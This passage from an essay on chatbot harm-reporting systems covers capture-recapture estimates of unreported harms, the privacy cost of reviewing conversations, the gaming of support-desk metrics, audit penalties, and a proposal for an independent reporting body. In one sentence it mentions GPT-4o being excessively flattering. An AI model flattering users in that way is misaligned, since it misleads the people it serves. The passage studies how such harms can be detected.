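An outside body could also take reports from users. In what Dai and colleagues call aggregated individual reporting, the body collects reports about one named product, combines them over time, and acts when they form a pattern. Many complaint systems stop after collecting reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying trends in those complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from studying them together.

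To find a pattern, the body has to allow for people who don't report harm. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, do this by comparing each group's share of reports with its share of users. Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's users are under 18, but a quarter of its harm reports concern them. They are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. This may be because they report harm more readily, but if they file at most 1.5 times as many reports per harm as the average user, their risk is still at least 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7 times the average. The test repeats this comparison for every group each time a report arrives, and uses a stricter threshold to account for the repetition.

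The researchers tried the test on old reports to the US vaccine database about myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the threshold. The alarm would have come between late February and late April 2021, before studies confirmed the pattern. But the researchers had the benefit of hindsight. Someone first had to know to count myocarditis, and that clue came from individual doctors' case reports.

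Comparing each group's share of the reports still works if an operator makes reporting harder for everyone, because the shares stay the same. If half as many harms are reported, collecting 100 reports takes twice as long, but the pattern is still visible. To hide it, the operator would have to discourage one group in particular, for instance by leaving the form untranslated. However, the test can't detect a fault that harms all users equally. It also requires each group's share of users, a figure that often only the operator has. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, lists missing usage data among the unsolved problems of reporting systems for AI. A regulator would probably have to compel operators to supply the data.

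Finding a pattern doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of those videos. YouTube responded in public but never said whether it had changed anything. Independent projects also tend to run out of money, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge. Customers may be better placed to act on reports. One hospital system collects clinicians' comments on the AI product that writes up their appointments. A large customer can press the developer for repairs or tell its own staff when not to use the product.

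An open reporting channel also attracts people who want to disrupt it. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (Laufer and Grupen, 2022) examines 5,164 call logs from 2017, kept by a US government hotline for victims of crimes by immigrants. Callers who objected to the hotline told operators about UFOs, played music or stayed silent. The spam covered 34 topics, compared with 13 for genuine calls, and entries longer than 150 words were much more likely to be spam. Within each topic the wording was similar, which suggests organised campaigns.

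Staff could easily spot most of those calls. Laufer and Grupen worried more about false reports that resemble true ones, and expected language models to make such reports easier to produce. Anyone with a chatbot can now write a hundred convincing accounts of harm in an afternoon, and a competitor or users angry about an update might do so.

The operator could attach a code to each conversation so that the outside body can check that it took place. This would stop people from submitting invented transcripts, but not from goading a chatbot into a bad answer, as some users did when GPT-4o was excessively flattering. The outside body would still have to accept reports without a code, because a bereaved parent may not have access to their child's account.

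The body could also follow up on a random sample of reports. If it contacts 50 of 1,000 reporters and finds that 40 of their reports are genuine, about 800 of the 1,000 reports probably are, with a plausible range of roughly 690 to 910. Whoever removes the false reports decides what counts as harm, so the operator shouldn't be the one to remove them.

### Estimating how many harms go unreported

Even an honest channel with no spam misses many of the people harmed, and its count means little until someone estimates how many. The most direct method is to read a random sample of conversations. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a month and outside reviewers find harmful answers in 20 out of 10,000. That implies about 20,000 harmful conversations, though sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 12,000 to 31,000. If users reported 1,000 of them, the capture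 rate is about 5%, with a range of 3% to 8%.

The sample has to be random. Reading only the conversations that software has flagged would take less work, but reviewers would miss whatever the software misses, such as a delusion that builds up over three weeks of polite conversation. Reviewers would also have to link each user's conversations, or they would count the same delusion many times.

Surveys can find harm that began after the user closed the chat. If 100 people in a large random sample of users say the chatbot harmed them, and 12 of those say they reported it, the capture rate is about 12%. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 20%. Boudreau and her colleagues used similar answers to estimate how much harassment a garment manufacturer's own channels had picked up. But someone who still believes a delusion won't describe it as harm, so the survey should include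 relatives. Hard garbling could make answers more honest among staff who fear their managers.

A cheaper method, capture-recapture, needs only two separate lists of reports. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many in a second catch carry the mark. Suppose an operator receives 200 harm reports through its product, an outside hotline receives 150, and 30 cases appear in both. The operator's channel caught 30 of the hotline's 150 cases, or 20%. If the hotline's callers are typical of everyone harmed, that channel caught 20% of all harms, so its 200 reports imply 1,000 harms in total:

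**total harms = (first list × second list) ÷ cases in both = (200 × 150) ÷ 30 = 1,000**

The two lists together contain 320 different cases, so about 680 people are on neither list. With numbers this small, the estimate would typically be off by about 150 by chance.

The formula assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. In practice, people who suffered badly are more likely to report to both. The next table shows how this affects the estimate when the true number of harms is 1,000.

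| | Severe harms | Mild harms | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Reported in the product | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Reported to the hotline | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Reported to both | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Estimate from the formula | 200 | 800 | 600 |

The severe cases raise the overlap from 30 to 50, so the formula gives 600 harms instead of 1,000. The operator appears to capture a third of harms when it captures a fifth. Estimating severe and mild harms separately and adding the results gives the right answer here, because the two lists are independent within each group. Real cases also differ in ways that nobody records, such as how persistent the person is, so the estimate will usually still be too low.

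Other mistakes make the estimate too high. The overlap between the lists shrinks if people who have used the button see no point in also calling the hotline, or if the body fails to recognise that two reports describe the same case. If the body matched only 20 of the 30 shared cases, it would estimate 1,500 harms instead of 1,000. Neither list can include harms that nobody noticed. If the conversation sample implied 20,000 harms and the two lists only 1,000, most of the people affected probably didn't know they had been harmed.

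Overlapping reporting channels have proved useful in aviation. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of wildlife collisions involving commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. At least ten other sources fed the main database. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of its reports and added details to another 7% that others had already sent. A bird in an engine is much harder to overlook than bad advice, so chatbot operators should not expect a reporting rate near 91%.

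### The privacy cost of reading conversations

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and any review of conversations exposes some of those things to strangers. In September 2026, Cox described contractors who sometimes read whole ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI was hiring hundreds of these contractors, who don't see usernames. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers. Someone who works with the prompts thought users had no idea anyone was reading them.

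A sample drawn to measure harm could be much smaller than what those contractors already read to improve companies' models. In the example above, reviewers would see one conversation in a thousand. Even if the added intrusion seems modest, using outside reviewers would give more people access to chats, and users who dislike the existing reading have no reason to welcome more. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a model's training doesn't, and that the law on such monitoring lags behind the technology.

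Asking users for permission would answer the main objection, but it would bias the sample. If users with embarrassing or desperate conversations refuse most often, the estimate will miss the harm it is meant to measure. A reasonable compromise is to tell all users plainly that reviewers may read a small random sample of conversations, let them opt out, publish how many do, and delete the copies once the count is finished.

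Removing names also prevents a reviewer who finds a plan for suicide from helping the user. The operator could keep a sealed key that links each conversation to its account, for use only in an emergency. That makes the sample less private, but few people would defend a system in which reviewers could only count such cases.

Surveys and capture-recapture intrude less because nobody has to read randomly chosen conversations, though matching two lists requires something that identifies each case. An operator could rely on these methods most of the time and sample conversations once a year as a check.

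### Scoring something other than the number of reports

Once the capture rate has been estimated, a company might score its support desk on that instead. This would be a great improvement, because the desk would want to hear from people, but it could still cheat. In the example with 200 reports in the product, 150 to the hotline and 30 in both, suppose the desk persuades 100 people who have already reported in the product to call the hotline as well. The hotline's list grows to 250 and the overlap to 130, so the desk's apparent capture rate jumps from 20% to 52%, although it hasn't heard from anyone new. The referrals would even look like good service. The hotline would have to ask callers who sent them and leave out those the desk had referred when calculating the rate.

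Response time is easier to measure and to fake, because an automatic reply counts as an immediate response. If only closed cases count, a desk can also improve its average by neglecting the difficult ones. Suppose it closes 90 simple complaints in one day each and 10 serious ones in 30 days each, for an average of 3.9 days. If it never closes the serious ones, its average falls to one day. The score should therefore include open cases, and somebody outside the desk should review a sample of the answers.

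A company could also score teams on how many causes of harm they fix, which comes closest to what reports are for. But a team can record one repair as ten, or fix ten trivial faults and leave a dangerous one alone. If the company weighted each repair by how many reports it explains, the team would have a reason to blame every report on a fault it has already repaired. The best check is to look for the same kind of harm in the next random sample of conversations.

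Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe how organisations often carry out risk management activities as ends in themselves, without asking whether they still reduce any risk. All these scores risk becoming the same kind of exercise. A score can also mislead when nobody games it. Their example is a health-care algorithm that used patients' past costs to measure how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Response time has a similar flaw, because it measures service only to the people who complain.

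Scoring operators on the estimated total of harms would remove much of the reason to lose reports. If the desk loses half of its 200 reports at random, the overlap with the hotline also halves, from 30 to 15. The estimate is still (100 × 150) ÷ 15 = 1,000, so the desk gains nothing, but the estimate's typical error rises from 150 to about 225.

The company could still lower the estimate by losing reports selectively. If desk staff knew who had called the hotline, they could keep those 30 cases and lose 100 of the others, which would cut the estimate to 500. The company must therefore hand over its list before it sees the hotline's. Even then, the people most likely to call a hotline may be the ones desk staff find hardest to ignore, and brushing off everyone else would lower the estimate even if nobody planned to cheat.

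### Making concealment cost more than disclosure

All of these estimates depend partly on the operator's records, so someone has to check those records. Auditors can start with the complaints that the support desk rejected. Suppose the desk rejected 7,500 in a year, and auditors read 150 and find three that were plainly reports of harm. Each wrongly rejected report had a one-in-50 chance of being in the sample. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, the penalty for each one the auditors find should be at least 50 times the penalty for a harm that the company disclosed.

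This charges the company only for the total that the sample implies, about 150 hidden reports, even if it sounds harsh. But three cases are too few to support the calculation, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 440. Reading 1,500 complaints would narrow the range to roughly 100 to 210 if the auditors found wrongly rejected reports at the same rate. A regulator should insist on a sample of about that size before it charges a large sum.

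Auditors can find only complaints that were recorded. To test the steps before that, they could submit invented complaints, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with its 20 reports to OpenAI. If 60 of 100 test complaints reach the final count, the operator is losing 40% of the complaints that users manage to send. Test complaints take staff time away from real ones, so auditors should use them sparingly. They also don't measure how many people never found the report button.

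A heavy penalty for hiding known harm can lead a company to avoid learning about harm. One remedy is to treat any user's allegation as notice, as the crash-reporting rules for automated cars do. Penalties for failing to report can also lead companies to file many worthless reports, as happened with American banks. Gailmard and colleagues would therefore require companies to report only a short list of severe events at first, and leave other reports voluntary. Companies that reported promptly and openly would not be punished unless they had been wilfully negligent. They might also be rewarded, for example with access to data from the whole industry. These recommendations draw on 21 studies of American reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, so we can only guess how AI companies would respond.

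Many missing reports will turn out to be honest mistakes, as they often were in hospitals. Auditors should count only clear cases against the company and use the doubtful ones to improve the definitions. If doubtful cases count too, the desk's staff will protect themselves by accepting every report.

### A proposal for a chatbot company

The design proposed below is untested. It combines parts that have worked in other fields with parts that nobody has tried.

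An outside body would run a hotline and a web form. Companies would fund both through a charge based on their number of users, because a charge per report would give them a reason to discourage reporting. Users could reach the form from the chat window in two clicks. If they complained to the chatbot, it would give them the link and explain that it can't pass on messages. They could send the report to the company, the outside body or both, and would get a receipt either way. Relatives could use the same form. It would ask what happened and who was hurt, since Wei and Heim found that companies' existing forms don't always record this. Support agents and engineers would have a separate confidential channel modelled on NASA's.

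Each quarter, the company would give the outside body its list of accepted reports, sorted by severity, before seeing the body's own list. The body would compare the two lists and estimate how many harms had gone unreported. A yearly survey and a small random sample of conversations would show how reliable that estimate was. For each company, the body would publish the number of reports, the estimated capture rate and the estimated harms per million users, with margins of error.

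Nobody's pay would depend on the number of reports. Support agents would have no numerical target, and engineers would have a modest one tied to estimated harm. A team that cut harm by a fifth while making reporting easier would get credit even if its reports increased. But with lists as short as the 200 and 150 reports in the earlier example, a fall of that size in one year could easily be luck. The company should average the estimate over several years before paying bonuses.

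Auditors would sample the rejected complaints, estimate from them how many reports the company had hidden, and fine it accordingly. The company would pay no fine for harms it disclosed, but it would still owe compensation to the people it hurt. Starting in one country would let researchers compare reporting there with reporting elsewhere.

The cost of processing user harm reports is hard to predict. NASA spends about $3 million a year processing its aviation reports, or about $24 each, but most of those arrive from airlines in a standard format. A distressed user's account of three weeks with a chatbot would take far longer to read.

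Injured people and the public could reasonably object that they need the same information to hold companies to account. A parent whose son has died wants to know what the company knew and when, and the best evidence might be a support agent's report that this design keeps confidential.

NASA's rules offer a partial answer, because they protect the report and the person who wrote it but not the facts. The FAA can still pursue a violation it learns about from another source. Under similar rules, a user's transcripts and complaints, and the company's replies, would not be protected. Allan Brooks could still quote the support agent's admission in court. The public would also learn more about each company from the published estimates than it does from an anonymised annual summary.

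Deaths are the hardest cases. Staff may keep quiet about these incidents, which matter most, if their reports lose protection, but protecting the reports means some families will lose lawsuits they should have won. Aviation can exclude accidents from its protection for reports because a crash leaves wreckage and recordings that investigators can examine even if nobody reports it. A chatbot leaves a log, but the company holds it and may delete it. A legal duty to preserve the log as soon as anyone alleges serious harm would probably help victims more than removing protection from staff reports, and it wouldn't discourage staff from writing them.
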